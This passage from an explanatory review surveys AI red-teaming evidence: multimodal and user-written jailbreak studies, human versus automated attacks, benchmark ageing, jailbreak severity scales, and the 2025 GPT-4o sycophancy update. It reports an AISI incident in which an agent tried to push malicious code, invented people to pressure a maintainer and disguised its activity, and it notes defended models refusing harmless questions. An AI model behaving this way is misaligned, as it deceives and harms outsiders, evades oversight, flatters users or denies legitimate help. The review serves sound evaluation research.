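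The later paper also tested Mexican Spanish translations. Pixtral Large had the highest attack success rate in English, at 50.5%, but in Spanish its rate fell to 32.0%, below Qwen Omni's 35.6%. Ford and colleagues found that in Spanish, role-play worked less well and harmful pictures with harmless captions worked better. They conclude that attacks through language and through pictures exploit separate weaknesses.

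The evidence for this is limited. Spanish lowered the average success rate across the four models by about six points for text alone and by four or five with a picture, so picture attacks as a whole didn't become more effective. The two languages also had different raters. The researchers correctly argue that a panel that was more lenient overall couldn't reverse the order of two models, but the panels may have disagreed about particular kinds of content.

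### Separating the picture from the wording

In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied the parts of a request separately. They combined 272 harmful requests with six ways of wording them, five kinds of background picture, and two ways of presenting the instruction (typed or written inside a picture). They sent the resulting 16,320 prompts to each of 16 models. GPT-5 scored the replies from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more, meaning usable harmful help, counted as a success.

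Typed instructions succeeded 50.7% of the time, while the same instructions shown as a picture succeeded 40.6% of the time. Gong and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, when they tested older models. The typed instructions in the newer test were also already worded to get past refusals, so showing them as a picture had less room to raise the success rate.

The average also hides large differences between models. The three largest gaps were about 50 points for LLaVA-OneVision and 34 each for Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The paper doesn't give the direction of each model's gap, but the average failure rate could be ten points higher for typed text only if these three models all failed less often when the instruction was in a picture. By the same arithmetic, at least two of the other models must have failed more often with pictures.

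Adding a background picture had a different effect. Without one, the success rate was 34.8%. A blank picture raised it by 2 percentage points, and a nature scene by less than 1. Pictures related to the request raised it by 8 to 13 points, and the largest increase came from a document that appeared to authorise the request. Wang and colleagues suggest that models trust signs of authority too much.

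Official-looking documents may not cause more failures than other images, though. Averaging the paper's results for each of the 16 models gives a failure rate of 46.7% with an authorisation document and 45.3% with a picture of something dangerous. Gemini 3 Flash failed least often with the document, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a relatively high failure rate with no picture.

These results conflict with Van Doren and Ford's less than they first seem to. In MMJailBench, a related picture gave the model an extra reason to comply with a complete request. In many of the red teamers' pairs, the picture was irrelevant or replaced words the model could have read more easily.

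The wording of the request had a larger effect than the image. Gemini 3 Flash gave usable harmful help 3% of the time when the request was framed as a system role and 63% of the time when it was framed as a story.

GPT-5 had the lowest overall success rate, at 2.2%, compared with 9.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was also the judge, so it scored its own replies, although in a check its scores agreed closely with those of human experts. Ford and colleagues' human raters ranked the two models in the opposite order, but that study used different prompts and a much lower threshold for harm.

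### When the model can't read the picture

A model that can't read a request usually can't comply with it, so poor eyesight can look like safety. Suppose the library asks its chatbot 200 questions about sequels, first typed and then as photos of handwritten notes. The chatbot invents a book in reply to 10 typed questions, or 5%, and 6 photos, or 3%. But it misreads 80 of the photos and answers with something irrelevant. A fairer rate leaves those out:

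failures / (replies − misreadings) = 6 / (200 − 80) = 5%.

The library should then compare this result with the result for the typed versions of the same 120 questions, because the misread notes may have contained longer or stranger titles.

Wang and colleagues used this correction and found that the models misread 4.1% of the instructions shown as pictures and 0.4% of the typed ones. Without these cases, the success rates were 42.3% for pictures and 50.9% for typed text, so outright misreading explains less than two points of the ten-point gap. Partial misreading could explain more, since a model that gets the gist of a request but misses a detail may give a less useful answer, which the judge would score below 4.

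If models follow instructions in pictures less readily, developers could use this as a defence. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests the idea against prompt injection by converting outside text to a picture before an agent reads it. Seven expert red teamers spent 144 hours attacking agents that received the content as plain text or as a picture. Of the 2,894 attacks they submitted, 386 worked on at least one model in at least one form.

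The paper's automated tests compare three conditions: an attack optimised and delivered as text, the same attack shown as a picture, and an attack optimised against pictures from the start. A developer who tested only the second condition could overestimate the defence, because a real attacker would revise an attack that stopped working.

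## Failures observed in deployed systems

Once the library's chatbot is public, its patrons decide what to send it, rather than testers. One patron pastes in a reading list full of spelling mistakes, and another asks for a novel her grandmother once described, though the description may combine three different novels. If the chatbot invents a title, someone may cross town to borrow a book that doesn't exist. Monitoring a deployed system reveals questions that no tester planned and shows which failures cause trouble. These failures can appear in less than a day, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

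### Jailbreaks that users wrote

Soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people began trading jailbreaks online. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts posted over about a year on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in public datasets. They identified 1,405 of these, about 9%, as jailbreaks. The share among all messages to chatbots may differ, because people post prompts they think others will want.

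Unlike a laboratory set such as AdvBench, which contains 520 bare requests, the collection showed how people build jailbreak prompts around a request, who refines those prompts and how long they circulate. The researchers found 28 accounts that had kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Five jailbreaks succeeded about 95% of the time against both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. Its persistence is arguably more worrying than its success rate, because it still worked after about eight months in public view.

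People who trade jailbreaks know that they are attacking something. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, looked at chat logs instead. They used two public collections of conversations with chatbots, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose users had no instructions to break anything. A language model extracted the tactics from messages that tried to get around a refusal, and the researchers grouped about 105,000 examples into 5,700 clusters. They then had a model combine several tactics with one harmful request. By their measure, this produced up to 4.6 times as many varied, successful attacks as earlier methods. (The bandit that Zymet and colleagues built later learned which mined tactics to combine.)

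The project also produced 262,000 training examples. Some are harmless prompts that look like attacks, included so that a model trained on them doesn't learn to refuse every request for role-play.

Neither study observed a typical group of users. The people in the chat logs had used free research services that recorded their conversations, and anyone planning a serious crime had good reason to avoid those services. Both studies are also dated. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have had plenty of time to train newer models on the published prompts.

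### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

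Nobody had to attack the model to cause this failure. Users asked about their plans and their writing, and the model praised them.

Before the release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour. One came from A/B tests, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their ratings and habits with those of users of the old one.

| Evidence | What it indicated | What it missed |
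|---|---|---|
| Offline tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good results | None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy |
| A/B tests | The users who tried the update seemed to like it | People can like being flattered |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | They worried more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |

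OpenAI gave more weight to favourable numbers than to its testers' unease, which they couldn't quite explain. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests were good evidence of what people enjoyed but weak evidence about flattery. Users were judging the models, and flattery appeals to users, so a flattering model and a better one would both have done well. Suppose a library shows patrons two reviews of their own unpublished novels, one honest and one gushing. If 70% prefer the gushing one, the library has learned something about its patrons and almost nothing about which review is accurate.

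The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and the A/B tests that followed also measured users' approval. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy.

After the release, OpenAI watched early use and user feedback over a weekend. By Sunday it saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended, so it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and started the full withdrawal on Monday.

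Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, had called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin". He was much happier with the second, which he compared to a good report on a service outage. It sets out several changes to the release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can now block a release even when the measurements look good.
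- OpenAI is adding tests for sycophancy to the set that a model has to pass.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the decision.
- Some users can volunteer to try an update before its general release.
- OpenAI will announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

The first and third changes matter most for red teaming because they let a tester's objection count before she has quantified it. The second change is easier to make but only guards against a failure OpenAI now knows about.

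OpenAI also wrote that many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. Even a carefully sampled set of test questions from that earlier year would have contained few such requests.

This account comes from the developer, OpenAI, which didn't publish the size of the A/B tests, the number of uneasy testers or an estimate of how many conversations went badly.

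### 122 runs on the live internet

In July 2026, an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached people who had no part in it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. This was a test, since the public could not use the models in this form.

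In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2 in a single run, so the remaining nine runs must have been with Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
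| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 | 21% | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 | 3% | 6 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 | 8% | 16 |

The same events give a rate of 8% if one counts runs, or 16 per 100 if one counts actions. The share of runs is the better guide to how often an operator would have to deal with an incident. The number of actions is more useful for judging how much an agent does once it has started, though it depends on how the investigators separate one action from the next.

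The zero counts for the five other models offer only limited reassurance. If each model had about nine runs, one as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would still have had no incidents about 12% of the time.

The runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used these accounts and files. Some of the ten runs might have been uneventful if an earlier agent had removed what it left behind.

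AISI says the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent and were not separate incidents. That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It looked up the maintainers and invented several people to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code.

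Neither the rate per action nor the rate per run reflects how serious the failures were. Suppose a library's ordering agent buys the wrong paperback ten times in one run and deletes the catalogue once in another. Counting actions makes the first run ten times worse, and counting runs makes the two equal, but a librarian would consider the deletion worse. Counting actual damage would give a total of zero, because AISI found no real-world harm. In several cases, however, AISI thought that the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on a person being careful.

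The 8% isn't an estimate of how often these models would misbehave for a customer. Besides the missing filters, some runs had faulty instructions that misled the agent into believing it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought that necessary for models with safety training. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behavior, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

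AISI doesn't yet know when the agent understood that its targets were real. The agent may have behaved worse because it mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise, although models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Scientific American reports that AISI still considered the Mythos 5 sequence its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

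AISI noticed the activity partly by luck. It began on July 25, and on July 28 a general security system flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Nothing was monitoring the agents' actions as they happened, so an agent that avoided Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and is checking past evaluations for similar behaviour.

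### Grading a jailbreak by severity

Security teams rank software flaws with a shared scale called CVSS. In 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released the first version of a similar scale for jailbreaks. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 3. Two measure severity and two measure likelihood.

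| Dimension | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing better than existing tools or models already offer | The model performs about as well as it would without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber activity without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can use it with little effort, and the model does the work automatically |
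| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The scores add up to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other scores can raise or lower the rating. For example, a jailbreak might get a model to help flood a website with traffic until it goes offline. Criminals already sell that service, so the capability gain would be zero unless the model did it better.

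An attack success rate measures how often jailbreaks work but not how much they give an attacker. Business Standard reports that Anthropic tested one set of filters with 10,000 jailbreak prompts and cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which means about 440 prompts still worked. The rate would be the same whether all 440 produced advice available from any search engine or a handful gave a novice the full abilities of the unprotected model. The Forum's scale separates these cases but doesn't measure how often a jailbreak works. Leaving that out is defensible when an attacker can automate attempts.

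The grades can become outdated because capability gain depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. The same jailbreak may score 2 this year and 0 in 2028 if other tools offer the same capability by then. If the jailbreaks found in a developer's models get lower grades each year, the developer's safeguards haven't necessarily improved.

Graders may also disagree, as Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers did about which attacks had succeeded. It is also hard to judge what a jailbreak adds to the tools available on the black market. The Forum plans to try the first version of its framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21, 2026. It advises against relying on the framework before then.

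Anthropic had published an early draft of its own severity scale when it made Claude Fable 5 available again after a suspension. Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's scale and the Forum's strikingly similar but couldn't confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's. OpenAI used related criteria to grade jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra.

None of these scales would have applied to the GPT-4o update or the Mythos 5 runs, because neither involved a jailbreak. People were using GPT-4o normally, and AISI had switched off the filters for the Mythos 5 runs with the developers' permission.

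### Complaints without a denominator

Suppose a library's chatbot has had 50,000 conversations and patrons have complained about 20 invented books. If patrons report one invention in ten, the chatbot invented about 200, a failure rate of 0.4%. If they report one in a hundred, the rate is 4%. The library can't tell from the complaints which rate is right. An outsider who sees 20 angry posts online may not know how many conversations there were.

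Users are more likely to report some kinds of failure than others. A library patron who asks for a book that a model invented will probably complain when staff can't find it. A patron whose bad novel the model calls brilliant has no reason to complain, at least until publishers reject it. Publicity also affects the number of reports, because people who have read about a flaw look for it and post what they find. Complaint counts can therefore make the rarer of two kinds of failure look more common.

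Researchers who find a jailbreak often have nowhere to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave says that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with any concrete route for such reports. He runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Even with those contacts, he finds that developers dispute how severe a finding is, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't promise to act. These conditions give people less reason to report flaws, so a developer may have few reports because it has made reporting difficult.

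Developers hold the conversation logs that would show how many conversations the reported failures came from, but they have good reasons not to publish them, since the logs contain people's private questions. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*, its member companies agreed in March 2025 to tell each other about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks. This helps the companies fix flaws, but outsiders still learn only what the companies choose to announce.

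A developer can estimate a failure rate by having people judge a random sample of conversations from its own logs. If the library checked 1,000 of its 50,000 conversations, it would expect to find about 4 invented books at a rate of 0.4% and 40 at a rate of 4%, enough to tell the two rates apart. For much rarer failures, the developer would need a far larger sample or a forecast based on the worst cases it has found, as Jones and colleagues do.

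Complaints are more useful for noticing a change. If they triple on the weekend after an update while the number of conversations stays the same, the library should suspect the update, even though it can't tell how often the chatbot invents a book.

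## Human, automated and benchmark results compared

Ganguli and colleagues' prompted assistant looked much safer on a static test of toxic language than when crowdworkers attacked it. A few other studies have compared two kinds of evidence directly, and which method does better depends heavily on the conditions under which each was used.

### Experienced testers against published algorithms

Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for other developers, ran one of these comparisons. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compares experienced human testers with six automated attacks, including PAIR, GPTFuzzer and GCG. The tests used 240 requests from HarmBench and four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence. The automated attacks had to succeed with a single message, while the human testers could hold a conversation.

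Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request and saw only a chat window. If the result was only partly successful, a second tester started from scratch. A reviewer checked each apparent success, and another tester tried again if the reviewer rejected it. Finally, GPT-4o also had to classify the reply as harmful.

| Defence | Human testers | Best single automated attack | At least one automated attack |
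|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The paper's main claim is that people succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences with reported single-digit success rates under automated attack. This is true of LAT and CYGNET, but people succeeded only 52% of the time against RR, and DERTA was weak against automated attacks too. The 0% success rates for automated attacks on CYGNET come from its developers' paper, which covered only three of the six attacks and may have used a different system prompt.

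The comparison between RR and LAT is more reliable because Li and colleagues ran all the tests on both. The two defences scored within two points of each other against automated attacks, but human testers broke LAT far more often than RR. A developer with only the automated results would have had no reason to prefer RR.

The researchers also tested a model that had undergone *unlearning*, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, using 43 questions about biology that could be misused. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity, but over 240 hours they recovered some of the knowledge that had seemed to be gone. The share of questions they recovered answers to was 25.6 percentage points higher than the share for all six automated attacks combined.

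The judging probably doesn't explain why people did better than the automated attacks. For both, a reply counted only if GPT-4o and a person each classified it as harmful. GPT-4o rejected between 6% and 12% of the jailbreaks that human reviewers had confirmed, which lowered the human rates.

It is harder to tell whether the advantage came from human ingenuity or from having several turns. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but some of those testers might have found a single message that worked if they had been limited to one. Separating the two effects would also require testing people restricted to one message and programs that can hold a conversation. The researchers suggest both as future work and warn against reading their results as proof that human red teaming is superior.

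The researchers estimated that human testing also cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, so a comparison with equal budgets might have come out differently. At 30 minutes each, first attempts at 240 requests could take up to 120 hours for one defence. The researchers released 537 of the successful conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts, partly to help others build better automated attacks.

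### People with and without programs

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 13 months of activity on Crucible, a public website with security puzzles, 30 of which involved a language model. In a typical puzzle, the user must get a chatbot to reveal a secret string of characters. Users could type into a chat window or write a program that sent messages for them.

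Altogether, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts. Only about 2% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 49% of the puzzles they tried. The main results count each user's work on each puzzle once:

| Approach | Share solved |
|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| Any automation | 69.5% |
| – automation only | 76.9% |
| – automation and work by hand | 63.1% |

The paper gives the share of users who automated as 5.2% in one place and 3% to 5% in another. Its other figures show that 5.2% is the share of user–puzzle pairs that involved automation, 347 out of about 6,600.

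Automated work had a higher success rate than manual work on 25 of the 30 puzzles, though often with very few automated users. This makes it unlikely that automation came out ahead overall only because people used it on easier puzzles.

Persistence is a more serious problem for the comparison, because Mulla and colleagues sorted sessions partly by how many messages they contained. They first counted sessions of more than 1,000 messages as automated and those of ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and two language models to find other automated sessions. In the end, automated sessions averaged about 473 messages and manual ones 8.

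Suppose every message has the same 0.5% chance of solving a puzzle, whether a person or a program sends it. By the repeated-sampling formula, 8 messages would solve the puzzle 4% of the time, and 473 messages would solve it 91% of the time. The example is simplified, because real users often came back for more sessions and repeated messages aren't independent, but it shows that a program can succeed far more often just by sending more messages, even if its messages are no better. Manual failures also include people who looked at a puzzle for two minutes and left.

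Automation still has the advantage of allowing more tries, since few people would send 473 messages by hand. The study supports the claim that people who automate solve more puzzles, but it is weaker evidence that a given user would have solved more by automating, because those who wrote a program were probably more skilled or more determined.

People working by hand were usually faster when they succeeded, though the paper's timing figures aren't entirely consistent. The researchers point out that people don't write a program for a puzzle they can solve by hand in five minutes. A similar effect may explain why users who combined both approaches did worse than those who only automated, since many may have turned to a program after failing by hand.

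### Why both results can be true

In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the two studies estimate different attack success probabilities. They differ in almost everything except the words "human" and "automated".

| | Li and colleagues | Mulla and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Get harmful help with a chosen request | Solve a security puzzle |
| Human side | Experienced testers with 30 minutes per request | Anyone who joined, for as long as they liked |
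| Automated side | Published algorithms with standard settings | Users who ran programs against the puzzle |
| Messages | Several turns for people, one for algorithms | Typically hundreds per automated session, a few per manual one |
| Success | Reviewers and GPT-4o agreed | The website verified the solution |

The most important difference between Scale's study and Crucible is what "automated" meant. In Scale's study, nobody adjusted the algorithms to suit a particular defence. On Crucible, the automated users were also human red teamers, with better tools, who could watch a program fail, think about why, and change it.

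Another reason the puzzles suit programs is that a program can check immediately whether it has found the secret string, and keep trying until it does. When success means getting useful harmful advice, the program needs a judge model, which will make some errors.

Each study also favours the approach its own company sells. Scale sells the services of human red teamers, and Mulla and colleagues work for Dreadnode, which makes the automated agent that Dheekonda and colleagues describe. That doesn't make either result wrong, but a comparison by researchers with no commercial interest in the result would be welcome.

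Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with promising ideas and that programs try out variations. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* also favours combining the two, because skilled people are expensive and programs can test continuously. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human judgement instead of replacing it, partly because the field has no standard definition of success for a program to aim at. At the library, the translator who tested the chatbot could explain why invented editions of Hungarian novels matter, and a program could then ask about 4,000 novels instead of 40.

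### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A defence can do well against a fixed list of attacks because its developers knew what was on the list. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, though the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of the 12.

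The study assumed attackers had plenty of computing power and examined whether they could break the defences, not how much effort that took. A defence that stops casual attackers may still be worth having, as long as nobody presents it as protection against well-funded criminals.

### How red-team findings become a benchmark, and age

Red teamers can turn their best prompts into a benchmark by keeping the list fixed and giving it to every model. Scale AI did this for a public leaderboard, described in *Adversarial Robustness*. Ten full-time red teamers wrote 1,000 prompts, each a single message. The leaderboard ranked models by how many of their replies contained hate speech or other content that is seriously harmful by almost any standard. Milder failures, such as endorsing a conspiracy theory, didn't affect the ranking.

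How testers produce red-teaming prompts affects which models the prompts favour. If the testers had kept only prompts that one particular model failed on, that model would have looked unusually bad. Scale's team therefore wrote about 92% of the prompts without targeting any model, and practised on three models that weren't on the leaderboard. Someone who hadn't seen any replies then chose the final set.

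Scale acknowledges that this didn't remove every bias. Its red teamers had trained most on Llama 2, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, so they may have known those models' weaknesses better. But the same models might have had an advantage if earlier attacks had ended up in their training data.

Scale marked the leaderboard as deprecated in January 2025, without giving a reason on the page. A fixed list of attack prompts loses value as developers train on published attacks and similar ones, and as attackers move on to tricks invented after the list was written. The prompts may also leak into training data, as with any fixed test.

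A list of prompts also stops distinguishing between models once most of them do well. For example, one model might fail on 3 of the 1,000 prompts and another on 6, with no prompt in common. If the models were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about half the time, but the leaderboard would still rank the first model higher.

Keeping the prompts private slows some of this ageing but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. Writing new prompts every year keeps the test difficult, but a lower failure rate may mean only that this year's prompts were easier. The library could keep its 80 translation questions for comparing versions and pay for a few new ones each time.

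### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise just because models have become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked how often this happens. The title refers to presenting gains in general ability as gains in safety.

The researchers first combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score. They chose the weights by principal component analysis, which finds the combination that varies most between models. For 26 chat models, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in all 12 tests. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

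ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It is 1 if the rankings match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If the library ranked five chatbots by general ability and by how rarely they invented books, and only the last two changed places, Σd² would be 2 and ρ would be 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. The library could then have predicted most of its ranking without asking about a single book.

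| Safety benchmark (a higher score means safer) | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS, on recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA, on avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval, on discrimination in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resistance to GCG attacks | −0.28 |
| Resistance to human-written jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| Resistance to TAP attacks | −0.43 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |

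About half of the safety benchmarks in the study closely tracked capability. Resistance to jailbreaks did not, so an improvement in resistance is less likely to be a side effect of greater capability. The negative values suggest that more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak, but with only 26 models, the TAP result is the only one large enough to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The jailbreaks were also fixed sets, so the results don't show how the models would have done against an attacker who adapted.

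When a safety benchmark correlates highly with capability, a higher score is poor evidence for a particular safety method. The benchmark can still be useful, because patrons benefit if the library's chatbot invents fewer books, whether the developer worked on the problem or simply trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability. They studied models from 2024 or earlier, so today's correlations may differ.

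### Whether a fix reaches new prompts

After developers fix a reported failure, they can test the fix on the original prompt, on similar prompts they held back, or with a new search. The results can differ widely. After Samvelyan and colleagues retrained Llama 2, it resisted almost all the held-back prompts but a smaller share of the prompts from a new search.

Nasr and colleagues found less benefit in defences that add protective instructions to the prompt. These instructions could block a fixed set of attacks, but about the same kinds of attack worked with and without them.

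Li and colleagues suggest that some defences failed because developers mostly train models to refuse in single-turn conversations. If so, developers could add longer conversations to the training, though this might again help most with similar conversations. Dinan and colleagues got better results from several rounds of attack and repair.

The best check on a fix is therefore a second search with the same budget, ideally by testers who know what changed.

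### Lower attack success and more refusals

A model can also become harder to attack by refusing more requests of every kind. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) cites work that found stronger defences often make a model less usable. Scale's testers noticed this too. One reported that when RR was asked a harmless question, such as what doctors do, its answer could turn into gibberish once it mentioned disease. Another found that CYGNET wouldn't discuss some simple, harmless topics. A third wouldn't have wanted to use any of the four defended models.

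These remarks come from an optional survey of people who spent much of their time trying to provoke refusals, so the remarks don't show how often ordinary users run into the problem. Feffer and Sinha mention a separate study in which models refused to explain how to buy a can of Coke.

Suppose patrons ask the library's chatbot 1,000 questions about sequels, 900 about real ones and 100 about ones that don't exist. The chatbot invents a book in reply to 20 of the 100. The developer could reduce this to zero by having the chatbot refuse all questions about sequels, but then the 900 questions about real sequels would go unanswered. The attack success rate would reflect only the drop in invented books. To detect the needless refusals, testers also need a set of harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, like the 40 real translations in the library's test.

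### When an average is the better evidence

Suppose an update raises the library chatbot's rate of invented books from 2% to 4%. If the library asked both versions the same 1,000 questions, it would expect about 40 invented books instead of 20, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The translator might well miss the change, because she could find an invented book in either version within an hour.

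Fixed tests are also easy to repeat, so a developer can run the same one on every version before release. If two laboratories disagree about a result, a third can rerun the test. Disputes about the judge are also easier to settle, because everyone can look at replies to the same questions.

A benchmark can't reveal a failure that its questions don't test for. Red teaming makes most sense when a single failure could do serious harm, when someone has a reason to look for one, or when the product is too new for anyone to know what to test. It also gives benchmark writers test cases they wouldn't have thought of.

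So the kind of result the library needs depends partly on the decision it is making. It needs rates measured in the same way to choose between two vendors. The worst thing a determined person could make the chatbot do matters more when the library is deciding whether to let it order books without a librarian's approval.

### Is red teaming too vague?

Feffer and Sinha based their warning about "security theater" on six red-teaming exercises, mostly by large AI companies, and 104 research papers. The exercises had little in common. Some testers had a precise goal, such as investigating risks to national security, while others were told only to look for harmful behaviour.

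All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to cancel a release. The developers usually proposed a fix, but often gave too little detail for an outsider to judge whether it had worked. Only half of the exercises led to published, specific examples. The paper warns that, at worst, a company can use red teaming as a stamp of approval by saying only that it did some.

They found that developers' public responses to outside researchers were mostly muted too. In one exception, OpenAI made ChatGPT less likely to reveal its training data after researchers showed how to extract it. The researchers told the company 90 days before publishing their paper, but the change came only after publication.

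The same review also contains good evidence for red teaming. In all six cases, red teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and Sinha therefore want better red teaming alongside other tests. Their list of questions includes how much risk an organisation will accept and who will be responsible for fixing what the testers find.

Their evidence is from 2024 and covers only what companies had made public, so a developer may have delayed a model for months after a bad result without disclosing it. OpenAI has since said that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a release, which addresses one of the complaints, at least as stated policy.

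*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that current exercises focus too narrowly on technical flaws in models, and that red teaming should be a small part of a larger set of tools.

Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote partly in response to such scepticism. They argue that their work goes beyond model benchmarks because it imitates real attacks on whole products, and the flaw they found in a video-processing product supports this claim. Their account answers the charge of narrowness well, but it answers the charge of vagueness less well because it describes only a few operations in detail, and Microsoft chose which ones.

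### Questions and blind spots

The table lists the main kinds of evidence about a model's failures.

| Evidence | Question it answers | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Static benchmark | How often does the model fail on these prompts, compared with other models or earlier versions? | Prompts outside the set, and attackers who adapt |
| Repeated sampling and forecasts | How likely is a rare failure after many tries or among many prompts? | Prompts from a different source, such as a newly invented attack |
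| Expert probing | Can someone with this knowledge cause a failure, and how serious is it? | Subjects and ideas that these experts don't know |
| Crowds and competitions | What do many different people find when they have this incentive? | Failures that take too long or pay too little |
| Machine-written tests | Which failures appear across a large number of questions or invented scenarios? | Situations the attacker model doesn't think of, or makes unconvincing |
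| Automated mutation and search | Can a program reach this failure within a stated budget? | Failures that the judge doesn't recognise |
| Controlled comparisons | How much does one change, such as the language, affect the failure rate? | Combinations that nobody tested |
| Observation of deployed systems | What goes wrong when people actually use the product? | Failures that users don't notice or report |
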